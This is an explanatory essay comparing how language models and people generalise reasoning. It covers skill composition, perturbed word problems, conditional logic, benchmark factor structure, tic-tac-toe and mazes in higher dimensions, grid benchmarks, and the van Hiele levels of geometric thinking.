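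The model did worse at combining skills. Sun and colleagues trained it on two skills separately, then tested it on problems that need both. For example, it practised finding greatest common divisors of whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials, and then had to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. Training brought no improvement on this combination. In another pairing, the model gained almost 70 points on one of the separate skills, but gains on combined problems were mostly 6 points or less. The model gained 7.5 and 15 points on the two best pairings, and these gains shrank or disappeared when the researchers replaced the practised skills with related ones.

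The hardest tests required a new strategy. In training, the model might count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's by going through the cases one at a time. In the test, it had *n* − 1 copies of each of three letters and had to count the words of length *n*. Listing the cases is hopeless here, but with unlimited letters there would be 3ⁿ words, and only the three that repeat a single letter *n* times can't be made, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3. After training, success on problems of this kind often stayed at zero. For one type of matrix problem, the untrained model solved 70% of the problems that need a method other than the standard one. Training on the standard method raised its success rate on standard problems by 56 points and lowered its rate on the others by 30.

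People also get stuck in a practised method, as Abraham Luchins showed in 1942 with problems about measuring out water. To get 100 units from jars that hold 21, 127 and 3, the solver fills the largest jar, then pours off 21 once and 3 twice. After several such problems, most people use the same method to get 20 units from jars of 23, 49 and 3, though 23 − 3 is enough. The loss on matrix problems is therefore not unique to machines. People differ more clearly from the small model in how readily they combine skills they already have, as Sun and colleagues point out, though the radiation problem shows that this is far from automatic.

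Results from a model with seven billion parameters and 1,000 practice problems are weak evidence about much larger models. Sun and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini without further training, and found that their accuracy fell from nearly perfect towards zero as problems got harder. On one type of problem, calculation made up less than 40% of the text in R1's failed attempts at the hardest level, compared with about 65% at the easiest, and guesses made up more of it. Its calculations were, if anything, more accurate. This looks more like stopping early than an inability to calculate. All four models date from the first half of 2025. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 needed strategies that nobody had found before, so the failure to find new strategies was not a limit on language models in general, though the proofs don't show how easily a model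 drops a habit on an ordinary problem.

### The same problem with different numbers

Changing the numbers in a simple problem should matter less than asking for a new strategy. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, using the Alice in Wonderland problem. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the task is to find how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is his sister too. The researchers made four versions that differed only in the numbers, all seven or lower.

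A June 2023 release of GPT-4 averaged 48% across four versions of the problem, but it was right almost every time on one version and wrong almost every time on another. With 60 attempts at each version, a model with a 48% chance of success on every attempt would almost always score between about 35% and 61% on each, so luck does not explain the differences. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus averaged 59% and 51%, with similar differences between versions, and most other models stayed below 40%.

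The models could do the separate parts of the task. They did well when asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has or how many girls there are in total, and the swings mostly disappeared. The last question has the same answer as the original. The models could therefore identify Alice as a girl and add one, but did not reliably count her among her brother's sisters.

Changing the numbers in a problem can also affect whether people solve it. Fischbein and colleagues (1985), in *The Role of Implicit Models in Solving Verbal Problems in Multiplication and Division*, found that pupils who correctly multiply a price by a whole number of kilograms often want to divide when the quantity is less than one. The pupils have come to believe that multiplying makes things bigger, and a quantity below one conflicts with that belief. The swings on the Alice problem are stranger than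 these mistakes, because no such belief would explain why a solver could manage one set of small whole numbers and not another.

Later success on the problem is hard to interpret because the researchers published it in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the following month, solved the original nearly every time, even when Bob replaced Alice, but performed poorly on an unpublished version that mentioned both of them. Contamination of its training data could explain this. To test whether contamination would produce such a pattern, Nezhurina and colleagues trained a small Llama model on examples of the original problem. The model went from getting almost none right to getting nearly all right, but still failed when both Alice and Bob appeared.

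Reasoning models did better. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59%, though its accuracy still varied widely between sets of numbers. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% across the friends version and two harder ones, and their accuracy varied only a little, but the researchers could not rule out contamination for either model. These models date from September 2024 to January 2025. Their results suggest that the wide variation was a weakness of particular models, not of every program that predicts text.

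Adding irrelevant information to a problem also leaves its answer unchanged. In one problem from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024), someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. Across many such problems, the extra information lowered models' accuracy by up to 65 percentage points, and o1-preview's by about 17.

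### What people add to "if"

Models are sometimes more consistent across wordings than people are. Suppose Mary says, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50," and Paul doesn't mow it. Most people infer that he didn't get the money. But if Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven," people infer that there is pizza whether or not John is hungry. Both sentences have the form "if A then B", and strict logic lets us conclude nothing about B when A is false.

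In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) gave such problems to 313 people and 25 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. People adjusted their reading to the content in all four languages. Some models followed the strict logic of "if", while others gave every sentence a single reading. Models trained for reasoning did no better than the rest by this standard.

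Morosi and colleagues rightly count the strictly logical answer about Paul as a failure to reason like a person, but psychologists count the strictly logical answer in the Wason task as correct. A model that ignores content would do well on the letter cards and badly on the lawn question. Whether this evenness is a strength depends on whether the model should follow strict logic or understand what Mary meant.

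### Tuning for a new kind of puzzle

A poor score on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle may mean that a model can't reason about it, or only that the model handles the puzzle's format badly. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) favours the first explanation. It reports that models performed poorly at inferring patterns from a few examples, even when they could choose from a short list of answers, and it attributes this to difficulty recognising new patterns rather than difficulty understanding the task.

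Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025), in *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, repeated part of that test with LLaMA 2, an open model from 2023. In one puzzle, the model must work out which objects turn on a light, and in another it must complete a sequence of shapes. It scored 26% on the first and 13% on the second, no better than guessing (33% and 12.5%). They then adjusted only the model's input layer, the table that turns each token into numbers. The model now solved both puzzles almost perfectly, about as well as when they adjusted all its layers. It still did badly on Chollet's visual puzzles in text form, which Yun and colleagues attribute to the puzzles' length and complexity.

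They argue that we shouldn't require an abstract reasoner to handle every input without adapting to it. A program that applies logical rules written in one computer language can't read rules written in another, but nobody concludes that it isn't abstract. They also cite Dennett's example of a thermostat, which would control the water level in a tank equally well if connected to different devices. More intelligent systems are less interchangeable than a thermostat, but they can adapt.

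The weak point is that tuning may have taught the model part of the task itself, as Yun and colleagues partly concede, because its input layer contains about 131 million adjustable numbers. Their test of transfer between variants of the shapes puzzle adds to the doubt. A model tuned on one variant needed only 80 examples of another to compete with a model tuned on all 8,000, but tuning on the first variant with its answers randomly shuffled helped almost as much. Shuffled answers can't teach a puzzle's logic, so most of the benefit must have come from getting used to its vocabulary. By contrast, Gick and Holyoak's hint told students nothing about rays or tumours and only prompted them to use what they had read.

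LLaMA 2 is far behind current models. It scored about 1% on Chollet's puzzles before tuning, while OpenAI's o3 scored 76% in December 2024. But OpenAI had already trained o3 on public examples of those puzzles.

### Which research tasks agents finish

Recent models remain uneven in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's coding agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer, finish without human help the tasks its researchers give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs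 for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, presents this as a contrast between a strength and a weakness. It may also be a contrast between an easy task and a hard one, since people might find monitoring easier too. Showing that agents are uneven in a way that people are not would require people's success rates on both tasks.

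OpenAI cautioned that the rise since March may partly reflect changes in the tasks its researchers assign to agents, not only gains in ability. This effect could be considerable. If an agent's only work was monitoring tasks, where it succeeded 79% of the time, and coding tasks, where it succeeded 25% of the time, increasing the share of monitoring tasks from a fifth to four fifths would raise its overall success rate from 36% to 68% without any improvement in either skill.

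### Whether an overall level remains

Solvers can be uneven in all these ways and still differ in their overall level of ability. Psychologists look for such an overall level with factor analysis, which examines whether a few underlying quantities could explain the correlations between scores on many tests. Two tests have a correlation of 1 if plotting test-takers' scores on one against their scores on the other gives a rising straight line, and a correlation of 0 if fitting a straight line to the scores doesn't help predict one from the other.

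Suppose each test score depends partly on a single shared quantity, called a factor, and partly on something specific to that test. A test's loading measures how closely it follows the factor, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. If algebra, logic and planning have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the correlations are 0.72 for algebra and logic, 0.63 for algebra and planning, and 0.56 for logic and planning. A researcher sees only the correlations and has to calculate the loadings from them. The square of algebra's loading is 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. A test's squared loading is the share of the variation in its scores that the factor accounts for, here 81%, 64% and 49%, or about 65% on average. With more than three tests, a single factor may not fit all the correlations, and the researcher then has to add others.

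In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A general factor typically accounts for around 40% of the variation in people's scores on a diverse set of tests. The figure can be much higher among language models. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed leaderboards, one of which covered 1,232 models, and found that one factor accounted for 85% of the variation. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) used a wider range of tests, with 29 models and 27 tasks, and found that three factors fitted better, which it identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

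A strong general factor doesn't mean that any single model performs evenly across subjects. If every model scored 40 points lower in geometry than in algebra, the two scores would have a correlation of 1, but every model would still be lopsided. The factor also need not be a single ability inside the models. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, and scores on a leaderboard that mixes small and large models may correlate because they increase with model size. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can also arise from many small, independent abilities if each test draws on a large number of them. This fits Pavese's point that better performance need not come from more of one inner quantity.

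A model's overall score is also of little use for judging its robustness to small changes. Nezhurina and colleagues list eight reasoning models' scores on MATH-500, a benchmark of competition problems, and on the friends version of the Alice problem. The correlation between the two sets of scores is only about 0.08. One model scored 94% on the competition problems and 0.3% on the friends version. The sample is small, and the MATH-500 scores all fall between 89% and 97%, a narrow range that tends to weaken any correlation. Still, an overall score seems more useful for guessing which of two models will do better in an untested subject than for predicting where either will fail.

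### Whether people have robust competence

Sceptics can take these failures as evidence that language models have no robust competence. On this view, anyone who has learned the structure of a problem can solve it with any names and numbers and can ignore irrelevant details, so a model that can't do this must be relying on something else.

By that standard, most people have no robust competence at conditional reasoning, since they solve the problem about beer and fail the one about vowels. Neither the market children nor the schoolchildren would have any in arithmetic. This is a strange conclusion about a child who can work out the price of potatoes and onions in her head. It is better to say that she can add and multiply in some situations but not others.

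The argument's defenders can answer that people and models fail for different reasons. A person who makes a mistake has lost concentration or run out of working memory, whereas a model never learned the structure. That may be true of slips in a long sum, but it doesn't explain failures on the Wason task, in which the four cards stay in view and the subject can take as long as she likes. It also doesn't explain why a child wrote 200 for four times 35. That child had learned the steps of written multiplication without understanding what carrying is for, and critics suspect the same of language models.

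But the comparison with people does not excuse every failure. Changing drinkers to letters, or a market stall to a written test, alters what a problem means to the person solving it, but changing three sisters to four does not. Someone who can explain why Alice counts as her brother's sister can almost always do so with a different small number of sisters. GPT-4 lacked this modest robustness on the Alice problem in 2023, even though it sometimes gave a fully correct explanation. The performance of o1-preview and o3-mini varied only weakly, which suggests that later models came much closer to it, at least on problems like these.

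## Reasoning in two, three and more dimensions

When a tester moves a problem from one subject to another, many things change at once, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a failure. Adding a dimension to a space changes less. Straight lines, right angles and reflections mean the same in four dimensions as in two, so the rule for solving a problem can stay the same while the solver has more directions to keep track of. A solver who knows the rule may do worse when there is too much to hold in memory, but should improve with practice or a pencil. One who has only memorised answers about flat shapes should fail as soon as a third dimension is added.

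### Tic-tac-toe in seven dimensions

In *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, eggsyntax gives seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe as an example of a game that is easy to define but extremely hard for people to play in their heads. On a board of side 3, each cell has a seven-digit address, with each digit 1, 2 or 3. Three cells form a winning line if every digit, read across the three addresses in order, stays the same, runs 1, 2, 3 or runs 3, 2, 1, and at least one digit changes. With two digits, this rule gives the rows, columns and diagonals of the ordinary game. With seven, the cells 1321132, 2222122 and 3123112 form a line, which anyone can check with seven short comparisons.

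We can count the winning lines by wrapping the board in an extra layer of cells, so that its side grows from 3 to 5. If we extend a winning line by one cell at each end, it reaches two cells of the new layer, and each cell of that layer lies on exactly one extended line. In *n* dimensions the layer has 5ⁿ − 3ⁿ cells, so there are (5ⁿ − 3ⁿ)/2 winning lines.

| Dimensions | Cells | Winning lines |
|---|---|---|
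| 2 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 27 | 49 |
| 4 | 81 | 272 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 37,969 |

Going from two dimensions to seven raises the number of comparisons needed to check a line from two to seven, but it multiplies the number of lines by almost 5,000. A person who loses track of the lines can still state the rule and apply it correctly to any three cells, and she would play much better with pencil and paper.

The load also depends on her method. Suppose she goes first and takes the centre, 2222222, and her opponent takes the corner 1111111. She takes 1222222, which threatens a line through the centre, so her opponent has to block at 3222222. She then takes 1322222, which threatens two lines, one through the centre to 3122222 and one through 1222222 to 1122222. Her opponent can block only one, so she wins with her fourth mark. All her cells end in five 2s, so she has to keep track of only two digits. The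 first player can force a win this way on a board of three or more dimensions, but good play on the flat board leads to a draw, so with the right method the extra dimensions make the game easier to win.

Someone who knows only this trick would still not know how to find every threat on a board with hundreds of marks. eggsyntax feels that failures so far outside people's normal experience shouldn't count against them. That is reasonable if the question is whether people can reason at all, but a tester who wants to know how far reasoning extends, in people or in models, needs to record such failures.

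### A maze with a fourth dimension

People can learn to navigate a space they have never lived in. In *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans*, Aflalo and Graziano (2008) gave five adults a computer game to play at home, and most played for 15 minutes to an hour a day over several weeks. The player travelled along a corridor with three right-angle bends. In the four-dimensional version, one bend went left or right, one went up or down, and one went "hot" or "cold", the names for the two directions of the fourth dimension. Red and blue tints on the screen helped players tell hot from cold.

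At the end of the corridor, the player had to turn and point straight back to the start, which was out of sight. The program measured the error as an angle, which averages 90° for random pointing. A player could do better than that by ignoring one stretch of corridor and using only three-dimensional skill. The researchers simulated a player who did this perfectly, with an average error of 28°, and counted a player as having learned the fourth dimension only if they clearly beat that figure.

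| Player | 2-D, last ten mazes | 3-D, last ten | 4-D, first ten | 4-D, last ten | 4-D mazes played |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9° | 17.0° | 97.2° | 15.7° | 194 |
| 2 | 3.7° | 13.3° | 78.6° | 15.6° | 82 |
| 3 | 3.7° | 11.6° | 64.3° | 7.6° | 52 |
| 4 | 1.9° | 6.6° | 62.1° | 16.8° | 62 |
| 5 | 10.0° | 14.8° | 72.5° | 28.1° | 164 |

Four of the five players succeeded, after about 1.5 to 5.5 hours in the four-dimensional mazes. Two of them ended up pointing slightly more accurately in four dimensions than in three. The players can't have memorised the mazes, because the program drew each one at random from a library of 100. They also couldn't treat hot and cold as a separate quantity to add on at the end. They could only move forward, so they had to turn at each bend, and every turn changed the direction of each earlier stretch of corridor relative to them.

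The fifth player's performance stopped improving once it matched the simulated player's. Aflalo and Graziano couldn't tell whether this person was unable to learn the fourth dimension or just needed more practice.

The four successful players' errors fell quickly at first, levelled off and then fell again, in one case abruptly at about the 30th maze. Errors were measured in degrees, which gives credit for near misses, so strict marking can't have produced the second drop. That drop may reflect a moment of insight. However, the researchers chose to fit a curve with two drops and two plateaus after noticing that pattern in the results, and five players are too few to show that people usually learn this way.

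Aflalo and Graziano suggest that the brain navigates by general rules for combining distances and turns, rather than by plotting positions on a built-in three-dimensional map, and that people can extend these rules to a new space with practice. Their experiment doesn't establish that anyone could picture four-dimensional space.

### The same rules on flat, solid and four-dimensional grids

The closest test for language models is *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, October 2026). It gave six models a grid of numbered cells in text form, the rules for changing it and a list of changes, such as reflecting a box or growing a region by one layer. The models had to write out the final grid without using tools. The grids had two, three or four dimensions but always about 256 cells.

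After one change, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about equally well in two, three and four dimensions. After eight changes, it got 60 of 64 grids exactly right in two dimensions, 47 in three and 38 in four. Over longer lists of changes, no model's score rose with the number of dimensions. If we treat the changes as independent steps, GPT-5.6 Sol's eight-change results imply an accuracy of about 99%, 96% and 94% per change. Differences that small would be hard to see after a single change. The model evidently could apply the rules in four dimensions, but did so slightly less reliably than in two or three.

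Some of the extra load comes from the grid itself. A cell in the middle of a four-dimensional grid has eight neighbours, compared with four in a flat grid, and its address is twice as long. After 16 changes, most of GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers differed from the right one in at most five cells. A mark of zero for the whole grid does not show how close these answers were.

A learner with a fixed amount of memory can also fail as the load grows. *MapFormer* (2025) describes small networks trained to keep track of their position on a grid. Moving in five dimensions is five separate one-dimensional movements, so a network that can track one of them needs only more memory, not a new rule, to track the rest. The paper reports that all the new networks managed three dimensions, but with the same number of neurons, one design managed five and another never did. Aflalo and Graziano's players had a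 harder task in this respect because their turns mixed the dimensions.

*TTT-Bench* (Mishra, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives less clear evidence. It tests models on choosing the best next move in ordinary tic-tac-toe and three variants. DeepSeek-R1 chose correctly 88.9% of the time in the ordinary game and 58.9% when the players put stickers on the corners of two joined cubes. For o3-mini, the figures were 79.6% and 52.2%. Familiarity doesn't explain the whole gap, since both models scored between 72% and 83% on two new games played on flat boards. But the rule changed along with the number of dimensions, because a player needs four stickers in one plane to win on the cubes, instead of three in a line.

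### Puzzles in a single row

Each puzzle in Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, tested GPT-4 on 50 of the easier puzzles, presented as text, and it solved 13. They then wrote similar puzzles in which each grid was a single row. GPT-4 solved 33 of 50 when it had to move a block by one cell, but only 12 of 50 when it had to move the block by three. The one-dimensional puzzles were easier on the whole, though they were also simpler in other ways.

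Turning a puzzle on its side gives a better-controlled comparison, because the number of dimensions, the rule and the size stay the same. In one type of puzzle, the solver fills in the space between coloured cells. GPT-4 solved 46 of 50 when the objects lay horizontally and 1 of 50 when they stood upright. The text listed the grid row by row, so the cells of a horizontal object appeared consecutively, while other cells separated those of an upright object. When a separate program listed the objects for it, GPT-4 solved 49 of the 50 upright puzzles.

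On this type of puzzle, then, GPT-4 could apply the rule but had trouble finding the objects. On the original ARC puzzles, the list of objects helped less, raising the score from 13 to 23 out of 50. Some of the reasoning was also already done in the list, because the program divided each grid into the objects that best suited the solution. A person would also struggle to read a picture as one long string of colour words.

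The load on a solver depends on how much of the space it has to consult to apply a rule, so larger grids aren't always harder. In *Foundation Models as World Models* (2025), GPT-4 predicted the result of a single move perfectly on grids of 5 × 5, 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 cells when it had a detailed description of the rules. The result of such a move depends only on nearby cells. Measuring the distance between objects requires tracking positions across the grid, and in *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025) GPT-4.1's accuracy at this fell from 76% on the five smallest grids to 8% on the five largest, which were up to 200 cells wide.

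### Solids in pictures

In *GIQ*, Michalkiewicz, Sokhal and colleagues (2025) tested models on pictures of 224 polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, such as the cube. They asked four leading models of early 2025 to name the solid in a picture. OpenAI's o3 named all five Platonic solids, the most regular polyhedra, but the models' accuracy was below 20% on several less familiar families. Showing three views of a solid or asking for step-by-step reasoning helped little.

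A low score here partly reflects a lack of vocabulary. The Johnson solids alone include 92 shapes whose names few people know, and the researchers did not give this naming test to people. But some mistakes were about shape. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, correctly described the faces of a solid with dents in it, then gave the name of a solid without dents. The model may have gone by general appearance, as students do when they begin solid geometry.

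The researchers compared people with programs on mental rotation, which means deciding whether two pictures show the same solid from different angles. On the hard pairs, 42 people with 30 seconds per question averaged 68%, and the best program got about 69%. Guessing would give about 50%, and the best people scored 90%. The programs were image-recognition networks with a small added classifier, not language models, so the result is better evidence of what such networks extract from a picture than of how a language model reasons.

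Newer models do far better in at least some three-dimensional settings. In *SpaceAct* (2026), ten models solved spatial tasks by acting, looking at the result and acting again. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93.2% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra 84.1% and Gemini 4 Argon 65.9%, while the other seven averaged 25.6%. The hardest task was a 4 × 4 × 4 maze with gravity, which none of the nine models that completed a run solved. The testers abandoned the run of the tenth, Claude Opus 5.5, which did best on the other tasks.

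### A four-dimensional sphere in symbols

The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere, and mathematicians define spheres of higher dimension by similar equations. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture held that any smooth four-dimensional space that can be deformed continuously into the four-dimensional sphere can also be deformed into it smoothly, without creases. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing a space that can be deformed into the sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the Lean checker accepted the proof of this one counterexample. In six papers posted with the proof, OpenAI also argues for further results, including that there are infinitely many such spaces, but the Lean proof does not cover them.

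A solver can prove something like this without picturing the spaces, as a simpler case shows. For a cube, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A picture frame made of flat pieces has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. No continuous deformation changes this number, so someone with only the counts could prove that a frame can't be deformed into a cube. Mathematicians call such a quantity an invariant.

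The new proofs use much more complicated invariants. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* that one proof distinguishes the new spaces from the ordinary sphere using surfaces built from pairs of parallel doughnut shapes. Morrison, a co-inventor of the algebra used in that proof, explains in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that a second proof uses monopoles, which are solutions to equations from physics. This second proof is the one with a Lean proof.

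Adding dimensions to a mathematical question about space doesn't always make it harder, because, as in tic-tac-toe, the extra dimensions can give the solver useful room. The original Poincaré question asks whether any space that passes certain tests for being a sphere can be deformed continuously into one. Stephen Smale settled it for five or more dimensions in 1961, Michael Freedman for four in 1982 and Grigori Perelman for three only in 2002–2003, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026).

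A program that manipulates symbols in this way can still count as reasoning about space, because its conclusion is about a space and its steps establish that conclusion. People work like this too. Hardly anyone could reason about four dimensions if doing so required an accurate picture of them. Morrison illustrates the algebra with a drawing of surfaces joining a few balls, which stands in for something that no drawing can show in full. *Shapes vs. Words* quotes Geoffrey Hinton's joking advice for picturing 14 dimensions, which is to "visualize a 3-D space and say 'fourteen' to yourself very loudly".

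Pictures are still useful for noticing what to calculate. *Shapes vs. Words* describes joining two identical four-faced solids made of magnetic tiles and seeing at once that they formed a pyramid with a square base. Gluing two four-faced solids together normally leaves six faces, but here two of the remaining triangles share an edge and lie in the same plane, so they merge into the square and leave five. The paper also tested three models from 2025 on a verbal description of the solids, four times each. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini-high never got the answer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got it once. In one failed attempt, Gemini calculated correct coordinates for every corner but didn't check whether four of them lay in one plane, which they did because they satisfied *x* + *y* = 1. When asked how many faces the solid had, Gemini was right three times out of four.

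### How much is due to perception

The rotated ARC puzzles are the best evidence that models fail at spatial problems because they can't take in the problem properly. Models of that time did worse with pictures. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, solved only two of the 50 ARC puzzles, and *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025) found that GPT-4o did best on 100 ARC puzzles when given only text.

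In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) propose a more specific cause. They argue that people inspect a complicated picture one part at a time, while models can go step by step only in words. In their test of geometric figures, models did worst on the concepts that took people longest. But people also made more mistakes on those concepts, so they may just be harder for both. The counting results are stronger evidence, because models counted overlapping shapes much better when each had its own colour, which would make the shapes easier to list in words.

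For recent models, the kind of question matters more than image quality. Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Parrots*, added visual noise to pictures of geometric and physical scenes, and no model's accuracy fell by more than 6.1 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 80% of questions about what was directly visible, but only 47% of those that required several steps. However, noise is only one way to make a picture hard to read, and a model might see every line clearly but misjudge which lines belong together.

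Perception can't explain the failures in *Shapes vs. Words*, because the models had no picture to misread. The text format doesn't explain the results on four-dimensional grids either. When Xu, Song and colleagues gave the models a grid and no changes to make, all six copied it almost perfectly, so they could read and write the format. They began to fail only as the changes accumulated.

The input format therefore explains much of GPT-4's failure in 2023, but much less of the text-based failures of 2026. A tester can separate errors in reading the input from errors in reasoning by giving the same problem as a picture, as rows of text and as a list of objects with coordinates, and by asking the solver to copy it first. If a solver copies the problem correctly but still can't work out the result of eight changes, reading the input more accurately won't help, though space to write down each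 intermediate grid might.

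## How students come to reason in geometry

Geometry is a good subject for watching people learn to reason, because a pupil can reach the right answer by looking, measuring or proving it, and a teacher can often tell which. Plato's *Meno* (1924 translation), which dates from about 385 BCE according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato*, contains one of the oldest descriptions of a geometry lesson. The lesson is fictional, so it isn't evidence of what any actual pupil did, but real pupils often make the same first mistake as the pupil in the dialogue.

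### Doubling a square

Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet for a boy from Meno's household who has never studied geometry. He asks how long the sides would be if the area were doubled from four square feet to eight, and the boy says four feet. Socrates draws that square, and the boy sees that it contains four of the original and so has an area of 16. The right length must be between two and four feet, so the boy tries three, which gives an area of nine. He then admits that he doesn't know. Socrates counts this as progress, because a few minutes earlier the boy would have told anyone the wrong answer with complete confidence.

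The right length is √8 feet, or about 2.83. No whole number or fraction equals it exactly, so Socrates invites the boy to point to a line instead. Socrates puts four copies of the original square together to make a square with sides of four feet, then draws a diagonal across each copy so that the four diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts a copy in half. The tilted square contains four of these halves and the original square only two, so the tilted square has twice the area of the original.

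Socrates concludes that the boy is remembering things his soul knew before he was born. A simpler explanation is that Socrates put the solution into his questions. He supplied the diagonals himself, and the boy could answer most of the questions with a yes. But the boy could follow the argument, even though he couldn't have found it himself. He did the multiplications, accepted that his own answers were wrong when he saw what followed from them, counted the halves, and said so when he didn't understand.

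Socrates doesn't claim that the boy has knowledge. He says the boy's new opinions are "like a dream" and would become exact understanding if someone asked him the same questions repeatedly and in various forms. Such questions would also show how much the boy had understood. For example, someone could ask him for a square with half the original area, whose side is half the diagonal. A boy who had grasped the argument might work this out, but one who had only learned to point at diagonals would probably choose the wrong line.

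### The van Hiele levels

In the 1950s two Dutch teachers, Pierre van Hiele and Dina van Hiele-Geldof, developed a theory of how pupils come to understand geometry. Pegg (1992) recounts that they had found the subject hard to teach in secondary school and wrote companion doctoral theses about it at the University of Utrecht. Pierre's thesis described levels of thinking, and Dina's reported a teaching experiment. Researchers number the five levels from 0 to 4 or from 1 to 5, and the second numbering leaves 0 for pupils who can't yet recognise the shapes.

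Shaughnessy and Burger (1985), in *Spadework Prior to Deduction in Geometry*, use the rectangle to illustrate the levels. If a teacher asked whether a square is a rectangle, students at different levels might answer like this:

| Level | How the student reasons | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Visualisation | From the look of the whole shape | No, a rectangle looks like a door. |
| 2. Analysis | From a list of properties | No, a rectangle has two long sides and two short ones. |
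| 3. Informal deduction | From definitions, and from how properties depend on one another | Yes, a rectangle only needs four right angles, and a square has them. |
| 4. Deduction | By formal proof | Yes, and I can prove that any shape with four equal sides and one right angle is a rectangle. |
| 5. Rigour | By comparing systems of axioms | Yes in Euclid's geometry, but some other geometries have no rectangles. |

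The proof at the fourth level starts from Euclid's axioms, which his geometry assumes without proof. Suppose a shape has four equal sides and one right angle. A diagonal divides it into two triangles whose sides match, so their angles match too, which means the opposite sides of the shape are parallel. When a line crosses two parallel lines, the two angles between the parallel lines on the same side of the crossing line add up to 180°. The angle next to the right angle must therefore also be 90°, and the same reasoning shows that the other two are right angles.

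The step about 180° depends on Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Non-Euclidean geometries replace this axiom, and the angles of a four-sided figure in them don't add up to 360°, so all four can't be right angles. *Thought Levels in Geometry* (1981) gives the absence of rectangles in these geometries as an example of what students at the highest level understand.

Van Hiele held that the levels are discrete and that students pass through them in order without skipping any. He also thought that each level has its own language, so a teacher who reasons at the fourth level and a pupil who reasons at the second may use the same words and fail to understand each other. *Thought Levels in Geometry* compares pupils to parrots when they have to work at a level they aren't ready for, because they then imitate the teacher or the textbook from memory.

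The van Hiele levels depend more on teaching than on age, unlike Piaget's stages of child development. Dina van Hiele-Geldof thought pupils could go from the first level to the second in 20 lessons, and from the second to the third in 50.

### Tests of the levels

The largest early test was a University of Chicago project led by Zalman Usiskin, which published its results in 1982. According to the University of Chicago School Mathematics Project's page *Van Hiele Levels and Achievement in Secondary School Geometry*, about 2,500 American students took tests at the beginning and end of a one-year geometry course. One test had 25 multiple-choice questions, five for each level. Students counted as having mastered a level if they got at least three of its five questions right, or at least four under a stricter rule. To be placed at a level, a student had to have mastered it and all the levels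 below it.

A student's level often depended on which passing rule Usiskin's team used, as one would expect if mastery comes in degrees. For example, a student with a 70% chance of answering each question correctly would pass a level 84% of the time under the lenient rule and 53% of the time under the strict one.

Dividing the scale into levels also hides differences between students in the same group. Mensah, Odro and Williams (2023) gave the test to 400 ninth-graders in Ghana and found that 56% were below the first level. Under either of Usiskin's rules, this group would include both a student who got two of the five easiest questions right and one who got none right.

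Usiskin concluded that the fifth level either does not exist or can't be tested. In *An application of the Rasch measurement theory to an assessment of geometric thinking levels*, Stols, Long and Dunne (2015) used his test with trainee teachers in South Africa, 76 of whom took it both before and after a geometry course. Before the course, they got 81% of the questions right at the first level, 65% at the second, 35% at the third, 16% at the fourth and 20% at the fifth. The first four figures fall in the order that van Hiele's theory predicts. But each question had five options, so guessing would give 20%, and the last two figures are too close to that to show much about which level is harder.

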